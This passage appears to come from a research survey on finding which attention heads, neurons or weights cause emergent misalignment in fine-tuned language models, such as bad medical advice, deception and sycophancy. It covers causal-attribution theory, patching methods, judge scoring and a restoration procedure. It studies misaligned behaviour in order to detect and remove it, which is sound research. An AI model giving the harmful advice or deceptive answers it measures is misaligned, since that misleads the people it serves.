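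The bounds collapse to a single value if the restoration never spoils a good answer. Tian and Pearl call this condition *monotonicity*. It resembles the monotonicity of f in the previous section, but applies to one set and to each answer separately. Only the top row of the table is then possible, so PNS = p₁ − p₀ = 0.38 and PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 0.76. Some American courts rely on the same formula when they ask whether an exposure at least doubled a plaintiff's risk, because a doubled risk makes PN at least one half.

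Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) stress in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* that monotonicity is a strong assumption. A treatment can help most people and harm a few, and a component can promote bad answers to some questions and suppress them on others. Zhang and colleagues show how to tighten the bounds without this assumption, by computing them within groups and then combining them. Suppose that 50 of the 100 questions are medical, and that the restoration lowers the number of bad answers to those from 44 to 0 but raises the number on the other 50 from 6 to 12. The totals are still 50 and 12, but the restoration must have fixed 44 answers, so PN is at least 0.88. It must also have made at least six good answers bad, so monotonicity is false and the value of 0.76 is wrong.

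When each group is a single question, random noise pushes up the estimated lower bound, because the calculation counts positive differences but replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a component has no effect, each answer has a 50% chance of being bad, and the researcher samples two answers per question in each condition. The estimated lower bound on PN would then average about 0.38, although the correct lower bound is zero. Zhang and colleagues reduce this bias by using one part of the data to decide which groups have a positive difference and another part to measure its size. They also suggest using larger groups if many differences are close to zero.

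The restoration keeps the rest of the model fine-tuned, so the PS in the table is the chance that returning the components to their fine-tuned values would bring the bad answer back in that setting. Testing whether the components are sufficient in the base model requires a transplant. If the base model gives no bad answers and the transplant produces 3 in 100, both bounds on PS equal 0.03. The same components can therefore have a PS of about 0.5 in the fine-tuned model and 0.03 in the base model, so reports of PS should specify the values of all the other components.

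### The same question, asked twice

A researcher can run the same question through the fine-tune with and without the restoration, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. If the model always picks the most probable next token, each question has one answer in each condition. The researcher can then sort the questions into the four types in the table and count them, without using bounds or assuming monotonicity. But this measures only the model's most probable answers, so it may miss a misbehavior that appears in one sampled answer in twenty.

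With sampled answers the problem returns, even for a single question. Suppose the fine-tune answers it badly with probability 0.5, or 0.12 after the restoration. One bad answer from the fine-tune and one good answer from the restored model do not tell us whether the restoration cured *that* answer, because the second run also used different random numbers. There are several ways to pair up the runs:

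- If both runs use the same random number between 0 and 1, and the answer is bad whenever the number falls below the model's probability of a bad answer, the restoration never spoils anything, and PN is 0.76.
- If the runs use independent random numbers, the chance of a good answer after the restoration is 0.88 whatever happened before it, so PN is 0.88.
- If the fine-tune answers badly when the number is below 0.5, and the restored model when it is above 0.88, no number makes both answers bad, and PN is 1.

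The two models and their probabilities are the same in all three cases, so PN for sampled answers depends on the sampling procedure as well as the weights.

*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) shows that PN and PS have single values instead of ranges if the outcomes under different settings are assumed to be independent. Galhotra and Halpern consider this assumption appropriate when the observed variables include everything that influences both outcomes. The assumption holds by construction when the researcher samples each answer to one fixed question separately. It fails for a mixed list of questions because the question influences both answers, so the researcher has to calculate PN and PS for each question and then combine the results.

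Giving both runs the same random seed shares the randomness only until their answers first differ by a word. After that, the same random number is used to pick between continuations of different texts. It seems safest to report both rates and the bounds, and to add a single value for PN only together with the sampling method that produced it.

### Why the "but for" test clears both causes

The probability of necessity (PN) is a graded version of the but-for test in law, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Restoring a component and checking whether the bad advice stops is a but-for test.

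Now suppose that two heads, *a* and *b*, form an OR gate for the vinegar answer, so restoring either one alone changes nothing. By the but-for test, neither head is a cause, and PN is 0 for each, although it is 1 for the pair. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this *overdetermination* with an example from philosophy. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it.

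According to Mueller, causes in neural networks often simply add up, which makes each of them visible. Because networks are continuous, a redundant cause can also have a partial effect, but that effect may be small. Suppose two neurons feed a third whose output levels off, and either neuron alone brings it close to its maximum. Removing one then makes only a small difference. Researchers would miss both neurons, because they usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some cut-off. Mueller also warns that such omissions may not be random, since networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

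In a related case, *preemption*, one cause acts and the other would have acted in its absence. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's can reach it. In a network, *b* might be a later head that is inactive when *a* has already written its output and takes over when *a* has not. As before, restoring *a* leaves the vinegar answer in place, though here it seems right to call *a* the cause and *b* a backup.

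### NESS, INUS and actual causation

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", to repair the but-for test. As *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) formulates it, A is a cause of B if A belongs to a set of events that all occurred, the set is sufficient for B, and the set without A is not. When either head is enough for the vinegar answer, {*a*} is sufficient and the empty set is not, so *a* is a cause, and so is *b* by the same reasoning. An irrelevant head *c* fails the test because any sufficient set that contains *c* remains sufficient without it.

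The philosopher J. L. Mackie had proposed something similar in 1965. An *INUS condition* is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Here the larger condition consists of head *a*, a question about the child, and the rest of the network. Together these are sufficient for the vinegar answer. Head *a* is insufficient by itself because it does not produce that answer unless somebody asks about the child, but it is a necessary part because the combination would not be sufficient without it. The combination is unnecessary because *b* could have replaced *a*. Head *a* is therefore an INUS condition, and so is *b*.

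*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* objects that the NESS test lacks a definition of "sufficient". For hybrids, we can define a sufficient set as an installing set. A component then passes the NESS test if it belongs to some installing set that would no longer be an installing set without it. This works when either head is enough, but it gives a doubtful result for a backup component. Transplanting *b* alone into the base model would produce the vinegar answer, so *b* counts as a cause even though it did nothing in the fine-tune. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that *structural equations*, which specify how each variable depends on the others, can make the test precise.

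Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also used structural equations to define *actual causation*, which concerns the causes of a particular event. Their definition applies the but-for test under a *contingency*, in which some other variables are held at chosen values. If *b* is held at its base value, the vinegar answer depends on *a*, so *a* is a cause, and by the same argument so is *b*. Further conditions limit which contingencies are allowed, so that a backup that did nothing does not count as a cause.

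*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified the definition by allowing variables to be held only at their actual values. In the fine-tune, *b* has its fine-tuned value, so one may no longer set it to its base value. The cause is then the pair of heads, and each head is only *part* of a cause, because the answer changes only if both heads change. When the behavior needs both heads, each one is a cause by itself. Halpern counts this distinction in favor of the modified definition, though he acknowledges that one could also see an advantage in the older versions, which call each head a cause in both situations.

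For weight swaps, the causes under the modified definition are exactly the removal sets that would no longer end the misbehavior if any component were left out. A researcher who looks for the smallest sets of components that end a misbehavior when restored together is therefore looking for its actual causes under this definition.

Holding variables at their actual values helps identify the cause in cases of preemption. In the fine-tune, *b*'s output was silent. If *a* is restored while *b*'s output is held at that silent value, the vinegar answer disappears, so *a* is a cause. Restoring *b* makes no difference whatever one holds fixed, so *b* is not a cause. A researcher can run this test by recording *b*'s output in the unpatched fine-tune and pasting it in while restoring *a*.

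| Test | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | *b* acts only if *a* is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| NESS, with installing sets as the sufficient sets | Both are causes | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Original Halpern-Pearl definition | Both are causes | Both are causes | Only *a* is a cause |
| Modified definition | The pair is the cause | Both are causes | Only *a* is a cause |

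These verdicts also depend on which variables the researcher includes. In Halpern's example, lightning and a dropped match are each enough to start a forest fire. If the causal model includes only whether there was a fire, the modified definition counts the pair together as the cause. If it also includes whether the fire started from the match, the lightning or both, each is a cause by itself. Similarly, two heads might be interchangeable if the researcher records only whether the model gave bad advice, but not if the researcher also records whether it suggested vinegar or something else harmful.

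### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values

Actual causation is all or nothing, but Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives each cause a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters who chose the winner has responsibility 1. Similarly, two attention heads have responsibility 1 each if the misbehavior requires both, but 1/2 each if either is enough to produce it.

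In the example of fifty equal contributors and a threshold of 34, restoring 16 contributors leaves exactly 34, and each of those is then decisive. Each contributor therefore has responsibility 1/17. With a threshold of 17, each has responsibility 1/34. The denominator is the size of the smallest removal set, so responsibility measures how many components must be restored together to make a difference. Responsibilities are not shares of the effect, since the fifty values of 1/17 add up to nearly 3 rather than 1.

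Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula naive and considers alternatives, such as halving the responsibility with each additional change or accounting for how many different changes would make the cause decisive. He also describes *degree of blame*, the responsibility that someone unsure how the situation works would expect a cause to have. A researcher who thinks it equally likely that the misbehavior needs both heads and that either is enough would assign each head a degree of blame of 0.75.

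Shapley values, which come from game theory, do divide the effect into shares. They add the components to the base model one at a time, record how much the score rises when a given component joins, and average this over all possible orders. With two heads and a score m, the value for *a* is

½ [m({*a*}) − m(∅)] + ½ [m({*a*, *b*}) − m({*b*})].

The first bracket is the effect of transplanting *a*, and the second is the effect of restoring it. The brackets are 0 and 1 if both heads are needed, and 1 and 0 if either head is enough. Their average, the Shapley value, is ½ either way, and also when each head contributes half of the effect, so it cannot distinguish these three cases. The interaction contrast is the difference between the two effects, so reporting it with the average would let readers recover both.

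With more components, the average also includes all the hybrids in between, so each of the two tests gets little weight, only 1/784 in a model with 784 heads. The fifty equal contributors each get 1/50 regardless of the threshold.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, show that testing each input at only two values can also miss an input that matters. Their example is a classifier that outputs "true" only if its first input exceeds its second by more than 1. All three inputs are 1, and the comparison values are all 0. No combination of ones and zeros changes the output, so the first input scores zero, as does the third, which the classifier ignores. They therefore also compute PNS at nearby inputs and use the highest value they find there as the score. Swapping components between two models has this two-value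 limitation too, because it tests each component only at its base and fine-tuned values.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) combines PN and PS with actual causation. It gives the example of a bank that checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have changed the decision, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, splits the responsibility about evenly between them, even though the bank never looked at her credit. The paper's method measures necessity and sufficiency while holding randomly chosen sets of other variables at their actual values, then averages the results. It ranks gender above credit, but gets the order wrong if nothing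 is held fixed.

Sampling makes this feasible for models too large for an exhaustive search. But if only a few of the possible sets reveal a dependency, as with a pair of interchangeable heads among hundreds, the sample may miss those sets or the average may dilute their effect.

### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

Language models compensate for missing parts. In an early example from 2022, researchers studied GPT-2 small on the task about Mary, John and the drink, and found "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. The researchers called these backup name movers and suspected that they arose from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

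McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as a general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's *direct effect*, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with its *total effect*, which is how far that logit falls once the replacement has also affected the rest of the network.

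The total effect of disabling a layer was usually smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though disabling it could also disrupt later layers. For example, when the researchers disabled layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In the middle layers, the network made up for about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that had contributed 1 unit appeared to contribute only about 0.3.

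Another component taking over accounted for only part of this. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer no longer raised it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains this with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Disabling the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. That looks like 70% compensation, but the network has no second way to produce the answer. A small but-for effect therefore doesn't establish redundancy.

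Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step before the output. That step divides the residual stream by its overall size, so if disabling a head makes the stream smaller, everything else in it is larger after the division. Much of the rest came from small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancelled less when the head was disabled. These groups differed between prompts. In one of the models, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

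They also doubted that backup heads serve only as backups. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when no other head is disabled. They may be later heads with the same function, which add little when earlier heads have already copied the name. Other heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have substitutes.

More recent work suggests that opposition between layers is part of normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often pushed in the missing direction, although they caution that this effect may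 have a separate cause. The next layer cancels some directions almost completely and reinforces others.

If the next layer also compensates for patched activations, it would weaken both tests, because it could replace part of what a restoration removes and cancel part of what a transplant adds. The amount of compensation may differ, however, because a restoration usually makes a much smaller change than the interventions in these studies. They replaced a component's output with its output on unrelated text, or rescaled it, while a restoration uses the base model's output for the same text.

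Most of this evidence concerns preemption or reduced opposition. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. A year later, Chen, Yang and colleagues reported OR gates in GPT-2 small, where removing one of two inputs did very little damage. This is close to such a demonstration, but GPT-2 small is small by today's standards.

### Telling a redundant component from an irrelevant one

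Restoring a head has little or no effect if the head is redundant or irrelevant. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives 50 bad answers in 100, the base model gives none, and restoring head *c* leaves 49. Head *c* could be either redundant or irrelevant. To find out which, a researcher can restore it together with other heads and then transplant it.

1. Choose a set R of possible substitutes. A backup has to react to the loss of *c*, so its output should change when the researcher restores *c*. A head that works alongside *c* need not react at all, and is harder to find. Heads with a similar function are natural candidates, as are heads that produce the misbehavior in a transplant.
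2. Restore R without *c*. Most of the misbehavior has to survive this, or there is little left for *c* to explain. Say that 46 bad answers remain.
3. Restore R and *c* together, and for comparison restore R with a randomly chosen head. If 45 bad answers remain with the random head and 4 with *c*, then *c* matters once R is out of the way.
4. Transplant *c* alone into the base model. If it now gives 40 bad answers, *c* is enough to produce the misbehavior, and the fine-tune did not need it only because it also had R.

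The transplant is needed because the joint restoration has other explanations. With a threshold of 34, any of the fifty equal contributors would pass steps 2 and 3 if R consisted of 16 of the others, yet none is sufficient on its own. A random head would reproduce that result only if it were another contributor.

| Restoring *c* together with R | Transplanting *c* alone | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
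| Ends the misbehavior | Produces it | *c* and R are substitutes |
| Ends the misbehavior | No effect | *c* contributes, but needs other components |
| No effect | Produces it | *c* is enough, and the fine-tune has a further substitute outside R |
| No effect | No effect | No sign that *c* matters, given this choice of R |

If *c* is itself a backup, it is inactive in the unpatched fine-tune, so using activation patching to paste its recorded output into the base model will do nothing. The researcher can instead record *c*'s output while the head it stands in for is restored, or transplant *c*'s weights. To find out whether R was already active or only stepped in when *c* was restored, the researcher can restore *c* while holding R's outputs at their values in the unpatched fine-tune. The bad answers will stop if R had only stepped in, and continue if R was already active enough to cause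 them without *c*.

Mueller likewise recommends both removing active components and injecting inactive ones, because a search that only removes components will miss substitutes. Injection also requires fewer experiments. In a model with 784 heads, restoring every pair would take 306,936 experiments, whereas 784 transplants are enough to find every head that can produce the misbehavior alone.

Both searches can miss components that act in combination. Suppose a misbehavior needs either heads *c* and *d* or heads *e* and *f*. Transplanting *c* does nothing because the base model lacks *d*. Restoring *c*, alone or with *d*, does nothing because *e* and *f* remain. Head *c* therefore looks irrelevant until someone restores it along with *e* or *f*. Researchers who claim that a component is irrelevant should list the sets of components they restored with it.

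## Choosing what to swap and how to score the result

Before testing for necessity or sufficiency, a researcher has to define both the component and the misbehavior, and either choice can change the result. For example, five attention heads might appear to cause bad medical advice when the researcher swaps in their outputs, but appear irrelevant when the researcher swaps their weights instead.

### Units of swapping

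| What the researcher swaps | What a positive result can mean | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A head's output | The output carries something the behavior depends on | Whether the head computed it or received it from earlier layers |
| The output of an MLP slice | The same, for a group of neurons | The same, and whether each neuron in the slice matters |
| The whole residual stream at one layer | What the later layers need is present by that layer | Which of the earlier parts put it there |
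| One direction in the stream | The behavior depends on how far the stream extends that way | Which components write to the direction |
| The weights of a head or neuron | Training changed something here that matters | Which later components turn the change into behavior |

Researchers can also swap the KV cache, which covers all layers but only the tokens already processed.

"A head's output" can mean the weighted sum of values or that sum multiplied by the head's output matrix. If the researcher pastes in the weighted sum, the receiving model applies its own output matrix, so the test excludes any change that training made to that matrix. Haseeb and Tahir paste in the result after the multiplication, which includes the change. The same choice arises for MLP neurons, because the model multiplies each neuron's activation by a row of weights before adding it to the residual stream.

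To swap a single direction d of length 1, the researcher changes only how far the stream extends along d:

h_new = h + (d·h* − d·h) d

Here h is the stream in the model under test and h* the stream in the other model. This transplant adds only as much of the direction as the fine-tune contains. Adding ten times as much might also produce bad advice, but that would show only that the base model responds to the direction, not that the fine-tune uses it.

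### Inheritance and the bottleneck problem

An activation depends on everything the model computed before it. A late head's output can therefore change because earlier layers changed, even if the head's own weights did not, as in the chain of two components above. We call this *inheritance*.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between denoising and noising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". In denoising, a researcher pastes that neuron's output from the "Nobel Peace" run into a run on random words. The model then produces "Prize", although the early head is still processing random words. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that successful denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a place that the necessary information passes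 through. Noising, which pastes activations from the random-word run into the "Nobel Peace" run, finds the head, the neuron and both words.

The largest swap at a single layer replaces the whole residual stream at every token. Later layers take no other input, so pasting the fine-tuned model's stream after layer L into the base model gives exactly the output of a hybrid with fine-tuned weights up to layer L and base weights after it. Restoring the base model's stream at the same point in the fine-tuned model gives the output of the opposite hybrid.

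If L is the last layer and training did not change the final output step, the transplant reproduces the fine-tune's answers exactly and the restoration reproduces the base model's. The stream then passes both tests perfectly for any misbehavior and any fine-tune, which shows only that the cause lies somewhere in the network. This is the *bottleneck problem*: a component can be necessary and sufficient simply because everything goes through it.

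Full-stream patches are still useful in a sweep over layers. If the transplant fails at layer 12 and works at layer 13, the two hybrids differ only in the weights of layer 13. Those weights therefore matter when earlier layers are fine-tuned and later ones are not.

The first cross-model patching experiments show why inheritance matters. Prakash and colleagues tested models on remembering which object is in which box. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. Llama-7B relied mostly on 72 attention heads for this task. Some found the position of the right object, others passed the position on, and a last group, the "value fetchers", used it to look up the object.

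Pasting only the fine-tuned value fetchers' outputs into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. The value fetchers come last, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in the heads that supply the position, and the result doesn't show that training improved the value fetchers themselves. Pasting in the outputs of the heads that pass the position on also helped substantially. Prakash and colleagues suspected that the gain came partly from additional components. The original 72 heads reached only about 73% in the fine-tuned models, where the full circuits had 175 heads.

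### Weight Patching

Swapping a head's weights into the base model transfers only what training changed in the head itself, because the head computes its output from the base model's own residual stream. The drawback is that some changes have no effect on their own. If a late head has learned to respond to a signal that only the fine-tuned early layers write, transplanting its weights will have no effect because the signal is missing.

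Sun and colleagues designed Weight Patching to find where training wrote a capability into the parameters. They use pairs of models, one pretrained and one instruction-tuned, and score the swaps with what they call a vector anchor:

1. They run the instruction-tuned model on prompts with an instruction, such as to write in capitals, and on the same prompts without it. The average difference between the two residual streams gives one direction per layer.
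2. They add each direction to the pretrained model and keep the layer where this best recovers the instructed behavior.
3. They score any model by how similar its stream at that layer is to the chosen direction.

With F for this score, the effect of component c is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close:

E(c) = [F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

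They average this over many prompts. The gradient estimate they use to screen candidates is a linear approximation of the numerator. For each weight in the component, they multiply its change during training by the slope of F with respect to that weight, then add up the products. About two thirds of the 20 heads ranked highest by this estimate were also among the 20 ranked highest by real swaps. In the smallest model, the screen took 4 seconds instead of more than 6 minutes.

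Their results suggest that instruction following has three stages. For the capital-letters task, the evidence is as follows.

| Stage | Components | Disabling them | Supplying them to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: create the signal | Early neurons | Large loss | Substantial recovery |
| Aggregation: collect and route it | Middle-layer heads | Large loss | Little recovery |
| Execution: turn it into text | Late neurons | Large loss | Substantial recovery |

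The execution stage comes after the anchor, so the anchor can't be used to score it. That stage was scored by how close the model's next-word probabilities came to those of the instruction-tuned model.

A high anchor score does not guarantee that the model will obey the instruction, so Sun and colleagues also checked the model's written answers. Transplanting the top 5% of heads and neurons recovered a substantial part of the instruction following, and components chosen by Weight Patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. They also used the component scores to merge a coding model with an instruction-following model. The merged model scored 54% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 40% for plain averaging.

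The three stages recurred across six tasks, but the individual components mostly did not. The 2,000 early neurons found for one task usually helped most on that task. These six were the tasks where the anchor worked, and on the rest of IFEval the directions were too weak to use, so we don't know whether those instructions follow the same pattern. "Source" means only the earliest place where this pair of models differs in a way that matters, at the level of whole heads and neurons.

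### Dynamic Weight Grafting

Ordinary weight swaps apply to every token. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the weights from token to token. It processes one token with a chosen mixture of pretrained and fine-tuned weights, stores that token's keys and values, and then changes the mixture for the next token. Researchers can therefore test which weights matter and at which tokens.

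One study fine-tuned four small language models on invented facts about which actors had starred together. The test was to complete a sentence such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" by naming the co-star. A model could attach the new fact to the first actor's name when it reads that name (enrichment), or look the fact up at the last token of the prompt (recall).

Using fine-tuned weights only at the first name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere except those two positions left accuracy near zero. Because these experiments swap weights, the second one also restores the original weights at the two positions, so the pair of positions is both an installing set and a removal set. In some models and sentences, either position alone was enough for good performance.

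Nief and colleagues then separated learning the fact from learning the task. Models that learn "A starred with B" often fail on "B starred with A", so the researchers trained one model on both orders and another on only the order they did not test. The second model had learned the form of the task but not the answers. Starting from that model, they found that recall at the last token depended mainly on the attention output matrices and the MLPs. Earlier work that disabled components had found attention more important than MLPs. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to their method, which replaces a mechanism without destroying the information passing through it.

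Their scoring is lenient, however, because an answer counts as correct if the right name is among the five most probable next tokens. In one Gemma example with fine-tuned weights only at the last token, the answer counted as correct because the right name, "Uta", ranked fifth, even though it had a probability of 0.8% and "John" had 90%. Stricter cut-offs gave the same overall pattern but made each place look weaker on its own.

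### Preference margins and written answers

A preference margin is usually the log-probability of the bad answer minus that of the good one. It is well suited to screening hundreds of components because it requires no sampling or judge and detects effects too small to change what the model writes. But the margin can shift a long way towards a fixed bad answer without the model ever writing that answer, and the margin and the written answers gave different results in one medical fine-tune discussed later.

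Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a margin can also move because a patch has damaged the model. Suppose the base model gives a good one-word answer a probability of 60% and a bad one 1%, a margin of about −4.1. If a transplant damages the model so that both answers have a probability of 0.1%, the margin rises to 0. This looks like progress towards misbehavior, although the bad answer is now ten times less likely. Reporting the two probabilities separately would show that both had fallen.

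A difference in length between the two answers also distorts the margin. If a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a bad answer of 40 tokens loses 4 and a good answer of 100 tokens loses 10, so the margin rises by 6. Using answers of equal length, or averaging the log-probability over tokens, avoids this.

Internal readouts have the same limitation as margins. Haseeb and Tahir choose their five heads by pasting each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measuring how far this moves the residual stream towards the fine-tuned model's along a misalignment direction. Loos and Eberle measure how close the patched model's next-token probabilities are to those of each original model, and caution that this measure may not match the behavior the model expresses. Such scores can be used to select candidate components, but a claim about bad advice has to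 be tested on the advice the model writes.

### Judges, thresholds and coherence floors

The misalignment rate for written answers depends on the judge and the scoring rule. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A restoration that appears to cut the rate by two thirds is therefore weak evidence unless the same judge and rule were used for both measurements.

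Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, reduce the noise by using two judges from different model families. They also average the possible scores, weighted by the probability a judge assigns to each, instead of taking the usual single sampled score.

A low rate of misaligned answers might not come from harmful content in the training data. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material, 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological themes. If a transplant produces 4% bad answers, the researcher should check whether an equally large transplant of random components does the same.

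Coherence floors keep gibberish from counting as misalignment, but they can also make a restoration look successful when it has only made bad answers incoherent. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 40 bad answers and 60 good ones, and a restoration turns 30 of the bad answers into gibberish. The floor removes those 30, leaving 10 bad answers out of 70, so the rate falls from 40% to 14% even though the model gives no more good answers than before. Studies should therefore report how many answers the floor removed. *BLOCK-EM*, for example, reported incoherence and refusals separately when it patched base-model prompt representations into a misaligned fine-tune, and both stayed at 0% at every layer. By contrast, when Loos and Eberle patched the whole cache in a task that required structured output, 17–41% of the answers collapsed into repetition.

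Lost ability is harder to spot, because a model can still write fluently when its answers are wrong. Domingues and colleagues test knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following separately, and flag any fine-tuned model whose average score falls by more than five percentage points while misalignment rises.

### Uncertainty across prompts

Many answers to a few questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. Rao and colleagues sample 50 answers to each of eight questions, for a total of 400. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is

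400 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 37.

Adding more questions would help, but taking more samples per question would make little difference. Gupta and colleagues note that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

Loos and Eberle use 43 to 150 prompts per task, with 20 answers each, and calculate uncertainty with a bootstrap over prompts. The bootstrap repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, and recalculates the rate. The middle 95% of these rates is the interval. A comparison of a patched model with an unpatched one should use the same drawn prompts for both and recalculate the difference between their rates each time. The bootstrap doesn't account for variation between training runs. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals omit this variation because they trained each fine-tune only once.

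### Surface features and eight behaviors

A precisely measured rate can still mislead about what has changed. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues where good financial advice seemed to cure a model within 40 examples, the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. Both the speed of the cure and its durability depended on answer length, and when they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers, the second round made the model misaligned again.

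Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change. Earlier research had reported that the LoRA weights turn sharply when misalignment begins. They saw a turn at around step 200 of the first training phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment and did not recur in later phases. The turn would therefore not have been a valid measure of misalignment in their experiment.

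The overall rate also combines different kinds of misbehavior. Domingues and colleagues tested 104 fine-tunes, from eight models and 13 datasets, on 3,202 items covering eight behaviors: toxic content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They excluded items from the domain of the training data. If r is a behavior's rate before fine-tuning and r′ its rate afterwards, they score the shift as

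Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so that 1 is the worst possible result and 0 means no change.

Rates on the usual eight questions correlated well with the average shift (0.84) but were a much poorer guide to which behaviors had shifted. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on those questions, the largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28, about four times what resampling the items would produce. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

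Patching results can hide the same differences. Suppose restoring five heads ends a fine-tune's deception but doesn't change its sycophancy. The overall rate of misbehavior would fall partway, as if the heads contributed partially to every behavior. The interaction contrast could also be positive for one behavior and negative for another, and average to zero. Scoring each behavior separately would reveal both patterns, if enough test items remain for each. Domingues and colleagues drop any behavior with fewer than 100 test items.

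## Running the restoration test

Once a researcher has chosen the components and a scoring rule, the restoration takes only a few lines of code. It is harder to choose the components and to rule out more mundane reasons why bad answers might become rarer.

### The procedure

1. Divide the prompts into two groups, one for choosing components and one for testing them.
2. Rank the candidates by swapping them one at a time, using a cheap score such as the preference margin.
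3. Restore the top few together in the fine-tune, since redundant components may show no effect on their own.
4. Sample several written answers to each test prompt, with and without the restoration, and give them all to the same judge.
5. Repeat step 4 with random sets that have the same number of components in each layer.
6. Count the incoherent answers and refusals in each condition, and test abilities that have nothing to do with the misbehavior.
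7. Apply the same restoration to a benign fine-tune, which is the same base model trained on harmless examples from the same field.

Experimenters can easily swap the wrong component by accident. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program that was supposed to set the output of one attention head in GPT-2 small to zero. Each layer of that model combines the outputs of all its heads with one matrix. The program set values to zero after this step, so it removed part of the combined output rather than the output of one head. The effects measured with the original and corrected programs had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

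Huang's tests for this mistake check that the code changes only the chosen head's numbers and does so before the mixing step. Haseeb and Tahir instead paste a model's own outputs back into it and confirm that nothing changes. That check is worth doing, but it would not catch this mistake, because pasting in identical numbers changes nothing even in the wrong place.

The random sets in step 5 should have the same number of components in each layer as the chosen set, because some layers matter more than others for almost any task. Huang chose five attention heads that seemed necessary for GPT-2 small to copy a word from earlier in the text. On new examples, switching off one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for heads from anywhere in the model and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind lowered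 it as much as the chosen five.

Even so, the five heads may not be specific to copying. Switching them off also hurt arithmetic, and the extra damage to copying was only weakly distinguishable from the effect of switching off random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.27 in a larger rerun). Beating random heads therefore shows that the chosen heads matter, but they might matter for nearly every task, so steps 6 and 7 are needed.

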